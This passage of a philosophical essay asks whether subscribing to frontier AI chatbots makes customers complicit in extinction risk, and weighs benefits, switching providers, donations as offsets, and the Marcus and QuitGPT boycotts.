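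Williams thought a utilitarian would have to tell George to accept, and would find the answer obvious. He objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest convictions as just one more preference to add to the total, and ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves.

Being replaceable doesn't by itself excuse George. If it did, it would also excuse the zealous chemist, since George could take *his* place. The prospect of slowing the research down might justify accepting the job. By Gardner's test for the arms dealer, George could rely on this justification if it were his reason for taking the job, but not if he only wanted the salary. Someone who cares only about slowing the weapons research should hope he accepts, whatever his motive. George would also have to carry out the plan, working slowly enough to matter and well enough to keep his post, possibly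 for years. Many people in his position would gradually start doing the job properly.

A customer's position differs from George's because the number of subscriptions usually isn't fixed, so nobody takes the woman's place if she cancels. A developer that is short of compute might use the capacity she frees to serve somebody else. But that customer would be no worse than she is, so she has no reason like George's to stay.

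George is better compared to a researcher who worries about AI and gets a job offer from a frontier developer. If she would be making models safer and the next candidate would do it badly, she may have a good reason to accept. If she would be training more capable models, she has to consider that she may be better at it than whoever the company would hire instead, in which case taking the job could speed up the work.

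Employees also find it harder than customers to say that they don't share the company's aims. Kutz discusses Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she must already have accepted her role in it. Pauer-Studer objects that this relies too much on psychology, because some people are very good at deceiving themselves. She prefers to ask whether a person's description of herself is consistent with the rules and aims that define her job, since a basketball player, for example, can't reject the basic rules of the game and still be playing basketball.

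By that standard, an engineer who trains frontier models can't coherently claim to have no part in building frontier AI. A woman who asks for help with an email can, because someone can be a normal customer while disliking everything the company stands for. An employee also usually contributes far more than $20 a month. But some employees are closer to customers, such as a receptionist at Anthropic, who can be replaced easily and has no say in what the company builds.

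### De Fine Licht on universities

De Fine Licht (2025), in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, asks whether participation can be wrong for an institution, and specifically whether a single university should ban or heavily restrict its students' use of generative AI. He says that more than 27 per cent of leading American research universities already discourage it. He leaves aside arguments that the students themselves act wrongly, such as Aylsworth and Castro's, and examines complaints about exploited workers, the environment, and students' privacy and learning.

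He divides arguments against the university into arguments from making a difference, which require showing that this university's own policy causes harm, and arguments from participation. In the second kind, the objection is that the university shouldn't take part in exploitation or environmental damage even if its policy changes nothing, for example because taking part symbolically endorses them.

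De Fine Licht thinks that arguments for a university ban based on the difference it would make mostly fail. Companies train general models for everyone, so they won't train fewer because one university has banned them. He cites an estimate that training GPT-4 used about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as 2,000 American households use in a year. (At typical American consumption it would be closer to 5,000, still a tiny fraction of the country's 145 million homes.) He considers Parfit's torturers and the principle that raising the probability of harm counts morally, but concludes that one university's effect is still practically zero. He dismisses the effect too quickly because, as Kagan argues, even a small chance of triggering a large effect can matter.

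He allows some exceptions. Students' use may affect how much water data centres consume, although a ban might only lead students to use AI secretly. Secret use would be worse for privacy, especially for poorer students who can't afford well-protected tools. Other universities might copy Harvard or MIT. Universities acting together could also pressure AI companies, which need their graduates and their business.

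He first replies to the arguments from participation by saying that bad practices aren't inherent to AI. A company could pay its data workers properly and still sell the same chatbot. Tools built on open-weight models are also further removed from any wrong committed in making those models. He then argues that a university's duties should fit its educational purpose. It could meet them by licensing carefully chosen tools and campaigning for better working conditions. A ban might harm its students, so even a university with a strong moral reason to restrict AI could face a dilemma.

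His most ambitious reply is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which rejects a principle because it leads to an absurd conclusion. The minerals and labour used to make computers and servers also involve exploitation and environmental damage. If a university must not take part in such things, it would have to give up its computers as well as its chatbots, and could hardly teach or do research.

This reply assumes that a strong reason against taking part always outweighs the reasons for it. But as de Fine Licht states it, the restrictive argument concludes only that the university has a strong *pro tanto* reason to restrict AI, which other reasons could outweigh. A university could have an equally strong reason to avoid computers made by exploited workers but keep using them because it can't function without them. It would find chatbots harder to defend this way, since few universities used them before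 late 2022. So the reductio refutes an absolute ban on taking part in wrongs, but not the claim that the university has a strong reason against it that must be weighed with others.

It is also weaker when the wrong is endangering everyone. Low wages and pollution occur in the supply chain of almost everything a university buys, so a rule against buying products that involve them would forbid a great deal. Very few suppliers are trying to build something that might kill everyone. A rule against paying those few would still be awkward, since many universities get their email and office software from Google, which is a frontier developer, or from Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI. Replacing that software would be expensive, but the university could stay open.

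De Fine Licht's reply that companies could change their practices is also weaker here. OpenAI could double what it pays data workers without changing its product. But if the wrong is building ever more capable models before anyone knows how to control them, a frontier developer can't stop without changing its main business. His point about open-weight models holds up better, because a university that runs one on its own computers pays the developer nothing. The danger therefore needs a separate argument, which works only if the developers are doing something wrong. None of this shows that a university should ban AI.

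### Whether building frontier AI is wrong

A customer can be complicit only if the developers are doing something wrong. The case against them is that they impose a serious risk on billions of people who haven't agreed to it. Not intending harm doesn't excuse them. Writing about military uses of civilian AI in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue that developers are responsible for outcomes they could reasonably foresee. They imagine a machine that kills somebody whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. You wouldn't be to blame for a death if you had never heard of the machine. Companies that warn their own investors about a catastrophe can't claim such ignorance. Trusilo and Danks add that developers can reduce their responsibility by taking steps to make the outcome less likely, such as thorough testing and monitoring.

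Some people think the risk is negligible or easily justified by the benefits of AI, and if they are right, ordinary development isn't wrong. Developers who take the danger seriously need another defence. Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, so it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to others. George's case is similar on a smaller scale, since a zealot will take the job if he doesn't.

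Unlike the arms dealer, Anthropic at least gives the right kind of reason, since it claims to build AI to make the outcome safer. But the defence also requires that Anthropic really is more careful than its rivals, and that its presence doesn't speed them up much. A new frontier developer adds a competitor, unlike George, who would be filling an existing post. OpenAI's response to Claude Code is some evidence that the second requirement isn't met.

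Other founders have reasoned the same way. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two helped found OpenAI that year. Some of its staff later left to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI. Each company can now point to the others as proof that AI is coming regardless, but they can't all be more careful than the rest.

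A developer might also be right to work at the frontier but wrong to move so fast. If Mowshowitz reads its prospectus correctly, Anthropic won't slow down alone, even though Amodei thinks slowing down would help. If its reason is that slowing down alone would achieve little, it is relying on the inefficacy objection, which is a much weaker excuse for a company of Anthropic's size than for the woman with the email.

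On balance, the defence could justify a company that was clearly more careful than the others and used its position to slow the race. It is doubtful that any frontier developer has shown that it meets both conditions. If one did, its customers would not be complicit in a wrong by paying it, even if the industry as a whole was acting wrongly. Its rivals' customers couldn't use the same defence, because they would be paying a less careful company, which is in the zealot's position.

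## Benefits, other suppliers, offsets and boycotts

Even if a developer has no good defence, a customer may be right to pay it if she does enough good with what she buys. If she doesn't, she might get similar help from another supplier, give money to make up for the harm, or join other customers in refusing to pay.

### When the benefit is large enough

*What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, estimates how much American adults would want to be paid to give up chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 and the median was $11.40. A minority evidently values chatbots very highly, but half would give them up for little more than half the price of a $20 subscription.

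The mean benefit is $1,494 a year. In the story of the cheap AI lawyer, each person valued her own life at $10 million, which makes the mean benefit equivalent to about 0.00015 expected deaths. The estimates for a Claude subscription ran from 0.01 deaths a year ($100,000) on the worried view of AI down to 0.000001 ($10) on the relaxed view. The mean benefit is therefore far too small to justify the subscription on the worried view and easily large enough on the relaxed one. For the median person, the benefit equals the expected harm at about 0.000014 deaths a year.

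This comparison is too generous to the subscriber. The survey asked about losing chatbots altogether, but someone who cancels can usually fall back on a free version, so she loses only what the paid version adds. She also keeps the benefit while the risk falls on people who haven't agreed to it, so a benefit that only equals the risk wouldn't be enough to justify subscribing.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised the industry for years, thinks the benefits are small in any case. In *The growing AI backlash*, he argues that outside coding and a handful of other fields, generative AI has been a net loss for society because of disinformation, fraud, surveillance and damage to education, among other things. His follow-up of 24 October, *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, added that month's wave of computer attacks to the list but conceded that the effects on employment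 had been milder than some people expected. Even if he is right, he is judging all uses together. A woman who asks a chatbot to explain her cancer diagnosis isn't defrauding anybody, and her question doesn't cause the harm that other users do.

### Whether people who work on AI safety should hold back

People who fear AI are the most likely to avoid it. If only they abstain, they may get less done than people who aren't worried, and influence over AI will shift towards the unworried. Someone who barely used AI tools, out of something like revulsion, raised this problem in 2023. Others have concluded from it that people working on AI safety shouldn't handicap themselves by avoiding AI.

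This can sound like special pleading, which means exempting oneself from a rule without a relevant difference to justify the exemption. One critic compared it to an animal-welfare activist who eats factory-farmed meat because it saves time he can spend helping animals.

For safety workers, though, the expected benefit of using a chatbot appears to be larger than the harm. If we assume that 2,000 people work on AI safety and that a year of their combined work lowers the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they save 8 million expected lives, or 4,000 per worker. A chatbot that makes one of them 1 per cent more productive saves another 40 expected lives a year, compared with the 0.01 deaths that her subscription causes on the worried estimate. The benefit would still be larger if her work were a thousand times less useful. The conclusion also doesn't depend much on how dangerous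 AI is, because a smaller danger reduces both the good her work does and the harm her money does.

To avoid special pleading, she has to let other people use the same argument. If a malaria charity can save a life for $5,000, and a chatbot helps its fundraiser bring in an extra $500 a year, that is 0.1 lives a year, ten times the pessimistic estimate of the harm, so the fundraiser may subscribe too. The argument depends on the good that comes from the use, not the user's field, so a safety researcher who subscribes to plan holidays has no better excuse than anyone else who does the same.

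She also has to ask what paying gets her that she couldn't get otherwise. The activist's excuse is weak because he could have eaten lentils just as quickly. Somebody who studies how the newest models behave can't use an old one, but a free version might be enough for writing a newsletter about AI policy.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that a safety worker's job helps. People tend to overrate the good their own jobs do, and some research that makes models more obedient also makes them easier to sell. Someone who gives up chatbots may also find it easier to start a conversation about why, although she will know less about the systems she warns people about. On balance, the argument for safety workers seems sound, but it covers fewer people and uses than those who rely on it may want.

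### Changing supplier

Moving from ChatGPT to Claude sends the same $20 to a different frontier developer. The switch reduces the danger only if a dollar does less harm at Anthropic than at OpenAI. One reason to think it does is that Anthropic's pass-through is probably lower while it has so much cash. The more popular reason is that Anthropic is more careful, but the 2026 evidence on that is mixed.

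Early in 2026, Anthropic asked the US Defense Department to guarantee that it would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused and labelled the company a supply chain risk. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours. A company that gives up business over one principle may be more likely to do so over another, though Anthropic's position on surveillance is only indirect evidence of how it would act on extinction risk.

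In the autumn, however, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #191* that it was similar to, but weaker than, the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress that would make developers publish safety plans and report incidents. He thought Dario Amodei's later explanation was better than the company's first ones but still found the situation troubling.

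Google's Gemini looks like a worse choice for anyone who leaves OpenAI over its military work. In April, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #166* that Google had signed a defence contract allowing any lawful use and had agreed to change or remove safety barriers on request. He called this far worse than anything OpenAI had done in the matter.

Using the free version of ChatGPT with training switched off reduces a user's contribution to the danger. OpenAI can still count her in the user numbers it shows investors, and it may earn something from her now that ChatGPT has begun to carry advertising. CBS News lists an $8 plan between the free version and the $20 one, so a $20 subscriber who needs more than the free version allows could cut her payment by 60 per cent and still use ChatGPT.

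Using an older model from the same company contributes almost as much to danger as using a new one, because the company still gets the money. In 2023, someone asked how to use AI without adding to its risks and was advised to stick to the previous year's models for extra caution. That might reduce the risk of a catastrophic use, but the person replied that they were worried about helping the companies.

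Waiting is a better idea. Another participant in that discussion planned to give OpenAI no money until its services were too good to do without. He supposed that the fourth generation of products would reach that point and that each generation would matter equally to the company's eventual success. By skipping the first three, he would withhold 75 per cent of his support and still get most of the benefit, because the fourth would be much better than the others. He also intended to tell only people who already took the danger seriously that he used AI.

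The plan clearly reduces what he pays over the years, but the 75 per cent figure is less certain. If AI is about to speed up its own development, as Anthropic has warned, the money he pays at the end could do more harm than the money he withheld would have done. Or early revenue might matter most, because it attracts the investment that funds everything after it. Nobody knows which effect is larger, which is a reason to count the dollars he pays rather than the generations.

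Running an open-weight model at home gives AI companies neither payment nor conversations. People without a powerful computer can pay a hosting company to run one for them, and then most of the money goes to a business that isn't trying to advance the state of the art. Some small AI products resell access to GPT or Claude, so it helps to check which model a product uses. However, Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that the most capable open-weight models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. His complaint is mainly against those who release them, since a model that thousands of people have already downloaded becomes no more available to criminals when one more person uses it to write letters. For most private purposes, a modest open-weight model or a free account seems the best way to keep the benefit while avoiding most of the contribution to danger.

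### Giving money to make up for it

In 2023 a man who expected to spend $480 on ChatGPT Plus over two years decided to give the same amount to two organisations that work on AI risk. Half went to GovAI, which studies how to regulate AI, and half to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He thought OpenAI was behaving recklessly but didn't want worried people to go without a useful tool. He admitted that he had no principled reason for matching the subscription price, except that it was an easy figure for people to agree on. He hoped that if others did the same in public, they would see that they shared a concern and might cooperate on it.

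Donating a dollar for every dollar spent is more than the $0.06 or $0.87 needed under the model described earlier. Whether any such donation makes the purchase acceptable is a separate question, which philosophers have studied mainly for carbon emissions.

Barry and Cullity (2021), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, ask when a person may do something that would otherwise be unacceptably risky because he also reduces the risk by the same amount. They think it depends on how he reduces it. Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, explains their view with the example of a man who goes boating on a river. His boat releases 100 units of a toxin, which on its own would cause one expected cancer death in the town downstream. On the same trip, he runs a machine that removes 100 units of the toxin from the water. Barry and Cullity call this *sequestering* and think it makes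 the trip acceptable, because the townspeople face the same risk as if he had stayed at home.

Suppose instead that the townspeople had already paid him to extract 100 units. He owes them the extraction anyway, so he can't also use it to excuse his boating. A similar problem arises for someone who has promised a tenth of her income to charity and counts part of that tenth as the offset for her subscription.

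In a third version, the boater has no machine, but his neighbour Ned is about to take an equally dirty trip. The boater pays Ned to stay at home and then goes himself, which Barry and Cullity call *forestalling*. The river ends up as toxic as if he had done nothing, but they think he still acts wrongly. In their view, the right comparison is with a river on which neither man goes boating, so he gets no credit for preventing someone else's wrong.

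Berkey thinks this goes too far. If the boater could either run the machine for $100 or pay Ned $100, it seems odd that the trip is acceptable if he runs the machine but wrong if he pays Ned, when the townspeople are equally safe either way. But Berkey agrees with them about the case where no machine exists. Nobody may go boating then, and by paying Ned the boater would be using Ned's bad intentions to get a permission that the boater couldn't otherwise have.

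A donation to AI safety is closer to paying Ned than to running the machine. A subscriber can't undo research that her money has already funded, but she can pay people to lobby for rules that stop developers from building dangerous systems, or to find methods that developers might use to make those systems safe. Either way, the donation works by changing what somebody else does. The nearest equivalent to the machine would be using the service enough to cost the developer as much as she pays it, but heavy use also adds to demand. So if paying would be wrong without a donation, both Berkey's view and Barry and Cullity's suggest that the donation doesn't make it permissible. If her expected harm is only 0.000001 deaths, she hardly needs an offset. A donation could make the difference only for purchases that were already nearly justified.

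One objection to carbon offsets is that the people they protect may not be the people the emissions harm. Berkey, in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, says this is Orri Stefánsson's main reason for preferring donations to the most effective charities. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity reply that changing who ends up harmed is different from making anyone's prospects worse. Because of the boater and his machine, one resident may get cancer instead of another, but when he sets out, nobody's chances are worse than if he had stayed at home. The objection is less serious for AI because extinction would kill everyone. A donation that made extinction less likely would protect the same people the subscription endangers, provided it worked before the dangerous system arrived.

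The larger difficulty is that nobody can measure whether offsetting works, because AI risk has no unit comparable to the units of toxin a chemist can count. A reply to the 2023 proposal said that safety research lacked ideas and people more than money, although GovAI answered that it did need money to hire. Someone who wants to save as many lives as she endangers might do better to give to the malaria charity. At $5,000 a life, a $50 donation would save 0.01 expected lives, the same number she puts at risk according to the worried estimate. But that would compensate humanity as a whole, not each person she puts at risk.

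If the wrong lies in complicity, a donation doesn't remove it. Someone who lends a burglar a crowbar has still helped with the burglary, even if he later pays for better locks along the street. *Carbon Offsetting* (2024) similarly argues that the net result of emitting is not all that matters, so we should offset but would do better to avoid emissions. Another worry is that offsetting might also excuse a rich man who kills somebody and then pays to save two others. Barry and Cullity's focus on each person's prospects helps with this case, because the murdered man's prospects are obviously worse. But it also counts against offsetting small wrongs, and it offers very little to a subscriber who can't say how her donation affects anyone's chances.

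She may still have good reasons to donate. Safety organisations can use the money, and she does more good by subscribing and donating than by subscribing alone. But she shouldn't treat the donation as permission to subscribe.

### Marcus's argument for a boycott

On 9 September 2026, Marcus, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, called for the public to stop using the technology altogether. His argument has four premises:

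1. The frontier developers are knowingly doing something irreversible and extremely dangerous without the public's consent.
2. They are already causing harm, and things could get much worse.
3. They have no serious plan for reducing the risks.
4. The government, which is too close to the industry, has no plan either.

So, he concludes, the time for a boycott has come.

Marcus supports premise 1 with statements by people inside the companies. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, had just written that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Marcus thinks people are too resilient and too widely spread for machines to wipe them out. He worries instead about engineered diseases, wars that disinformation starts or worsens, and attacks on critical infrastructure. Hubinger's statement is therefore a slightly awkward basis for Marcus's case, but it still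 counts against the developers, because a man who fires a gun that he believes is loaded acts recklessly even if it turns out to be empty. The statement is much weaker evidence for the disasters that Marcus himself expects.

The incidents of 2026 support premise 2 as far as present harm goes. Premise 3 also has support from Hubinger, who wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making sure that an AI far more capable than people does what they want. Marcus says language models are unreliable because they work by probabilities, whereas no search engine or route planner has ever broken into a website by itself. This explanation seems wrong. A route planner can only plan routes, so it can't break into websites. One can also set up a language model to give the same answer every time, and the answer may still be wrong. Marcus's objection to giving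 such systems access to the internet is stronger.

Premise 4 is mostly right about Congress. Marcus testified to the Senate in 2023 and complains that nothing substantial has come to a vote since. But lawmakers from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which would create an emergency power to shut systems down. On first reading, Mowshowitz thought enforcement would depend on a single official, who might not be interested.

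Even if all four premises are true, they show only that somebody ought to stop the developers. Marcus needs a further premise, that refusing to use AI would help to stop them, and he hardly argues for it. He calls a boycott "a last but possibly necessary resort", to end once the developers have reformed. The programmer Alice Cecile (2026), who shares many of his fears, denies the further premise in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*. Cecile thinks boycotts and regulation might help but won't work, because nobody can uninvent AI. But Marcus wants only a pause in building, or at least in deploying, AI that people can't trust, and a fall in revenue could contribute to that without ending AI for good.

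Marcus expects the objection that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the world may get the same dangerous systems anyway. He answers that it is time to make a deal with China. He also endorses the journalist Derek Thompson's point that if companies build something they think is dangerous on the grounds that China will build it anyway, they had better be very sure that it will.

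Thompson's point is a good one, but only governments can make the proposed deal, and according to premise 4 the American government won't act. A boycott might put pressure on it, but that adds a step between cancelled subscriptions and safety. An individual has a better reply. If her $240 is too little to endanger anyone, it is also too little to decide a race with China, so a user who finds the inefficacy objection convincing can't use China as a reason to keep paying. The China objection is stronger against a boycott large enough to slow the American companies down, though how strong depends on how far behind the Chinese companies are. Mowshowitz judged in April that V4, the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was not at the frontier and that a shortage of compute was holding the company back.

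### QuitGPT

Dozens of left-leaning activists in their teens and twenties started QuitGPT, the largest actual boycott, in the United States in late January 2026. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that they objected to the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave to a political fund supporting President Trump. They also objected to the immigration authorities' use of a screening tool built on ChatGPT. By June, Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, was describing wider concerns about OpenAI's power and ambitions, but the danger of more capable AI has never been the campaign's main theme.

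The boycott's reported numbers grew quickly and are hard to interpret. In mid-February the organisers said 17,000 people had signed up on the website. Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* (2026) reports an independently unverified claim of 700,000 pledges that month. The claim later rose to more than 1.2 million, and by early March to 2.5 million. KTVU notes that the last figure includes people who had only shared news of the boycott on social media.

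If 1.2 billion people use chatbots every week, the 1.2 million who pledged amount to one in a thousand of them. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so many of those who pledged probably had no subscription to cancel. Even if all of them had been paying $20 a month and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would lose $288 million, less than 1 per cent of the roughly $35 billion in revenue implied by the forecasts for 2026.

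Even that overstates the effect, because many of these customers would have left anyway. The bank PNC found that the average AI subscription lasts seven months, according to CBS News. An October working paper based on American card payments, described in Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, estimates that only 20 to 45 per cent of customers still pay the same provider after a year. One of the boycotters in the *MIT Technology Review* report, a software developer in Singapore, was already tired of ChatGPT's coding when he heard about Brockman's donation.

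Anthropic gained from the dispute with the Pentagon. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store, and The Next Web (2026) reports that sign-ups spiked in March and that the number of American consumers paying for Claude grew by about 75 per cent between January and mid-May. But The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026) dates the turning point in consumer spending on Claude to around the end of 2025, before QuitGPT existed, and the working paper finds that customers switch most around major model releases. None of these figures separates the effect of the boycott from that of a better product, and none shows a fall in OpenAI's revenue.

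QuitGPT's organisers believe that the most successful boycotts were narrow and easy, according to Resist and Unsubscribe, a related campaign against large technology companies. QuitGPT is easy because it recommends Claude and Gemini as replacements, but this means it does very little about the danger of AI, since the money moves from one frontier developer to two others. Marcus's boycott would take money away from all three, but far fewer people are likely to join because it asks them to give up something that some users value at more than $100 a month.

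### Whether there is a duty to join

Cancelling a subscription keeps a little money from the developer, and so avoids some expected harm, whether or not anyone else cancels. Putting pressure on the developer, however, depends on other people cancelling too. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, told *MIT Technology Review* that a small wave of cancellations rarely sways a company but that a large enough one can.

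Suppose OpenAI would accept a safety demand once 10 million subscribers had left, and that this would lower the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, saving 800,000 expected lives. If a subscriber thinks that any number of departures up to 40 million is equally likely, the chance that hers completes the 10 million is one in 40 million. Joining then saves

800,000 / 40,000,000 = 0.02 expected lives

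which is twice what she would save by withholding her money on the worried estimate. If she is confident that no more than 2 million people will ever join, the pressure she adds is worth nothing. It is also worth nothing if 20 million have already left, although she might then owe it to them not to enjoy the result while leaving the sacrifice to others.

So there is a duty to join a boycott to add pressure only while success is possible but not yet certain. Even before that condition holds, she can promise to cancel if a stated number of others promise the same, and she gives up nothing if the number is never reached. QuitGPT instead asked people to leave immediately and counted them as they left. A conditional pledge would suit Marcus's boycott particularly well, because a person who gives up all generative AI alone sacrifices a lot and achieves little.

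Rutger Bregman's comparison with the Montgomery bus boycott shows how much the number of participants matters. Black passengers made up about three-quarters of the bus company's riders, and nearly all of them stayed away for more than a year. Even then, segregation on the buses ended because of a court ruling.

In a 2012 article, the philosopher Waheed Hussain raised a different worry, that ethical consumerism may be an impermissible form of vigilantism. When consumers use their buying power to force social change, they settle matters of common concern outside the democratic process, and people with more money to spend have more say. But he thought such campaigns could be acceptable if they respected basic liberties, addressed something the legislature had not adequately dealt with, and worked as a first step towards legislation rather than a substitute for it.

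Marcus's boycott does fairly well by this standard. He would prefer legislation, and the developers are imposing a risk on the public that no democratic body has approved. It is less clear who would decide that the developers had reformed. Part of the reasoning behind QuitGPT does worse. Its founders took inspiration from the marketing professor Scott Galloway, who hoped that a loss of subscribers would unsettle the stock market and that the threat of a downturn would sway the president. That would pressure an elected government by threatening the livelihoods of people outside the dispute. QuitGPT's later campaign, *Bleeding the Future*, is closer to what Hussain had in mind. QuitGPT and more than 50 other groups ask politicians to refuse money from a fund that opposes AI regulation and is backed by Brockman and others.

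Hussain's worry doesn't apply to someone who cancels only because she doesn't want her own money to pay for more dangerous AI. She isn't trying to force a decision on anybody, so she needs no more democratic authority to cancel than she would to switch newspapers.
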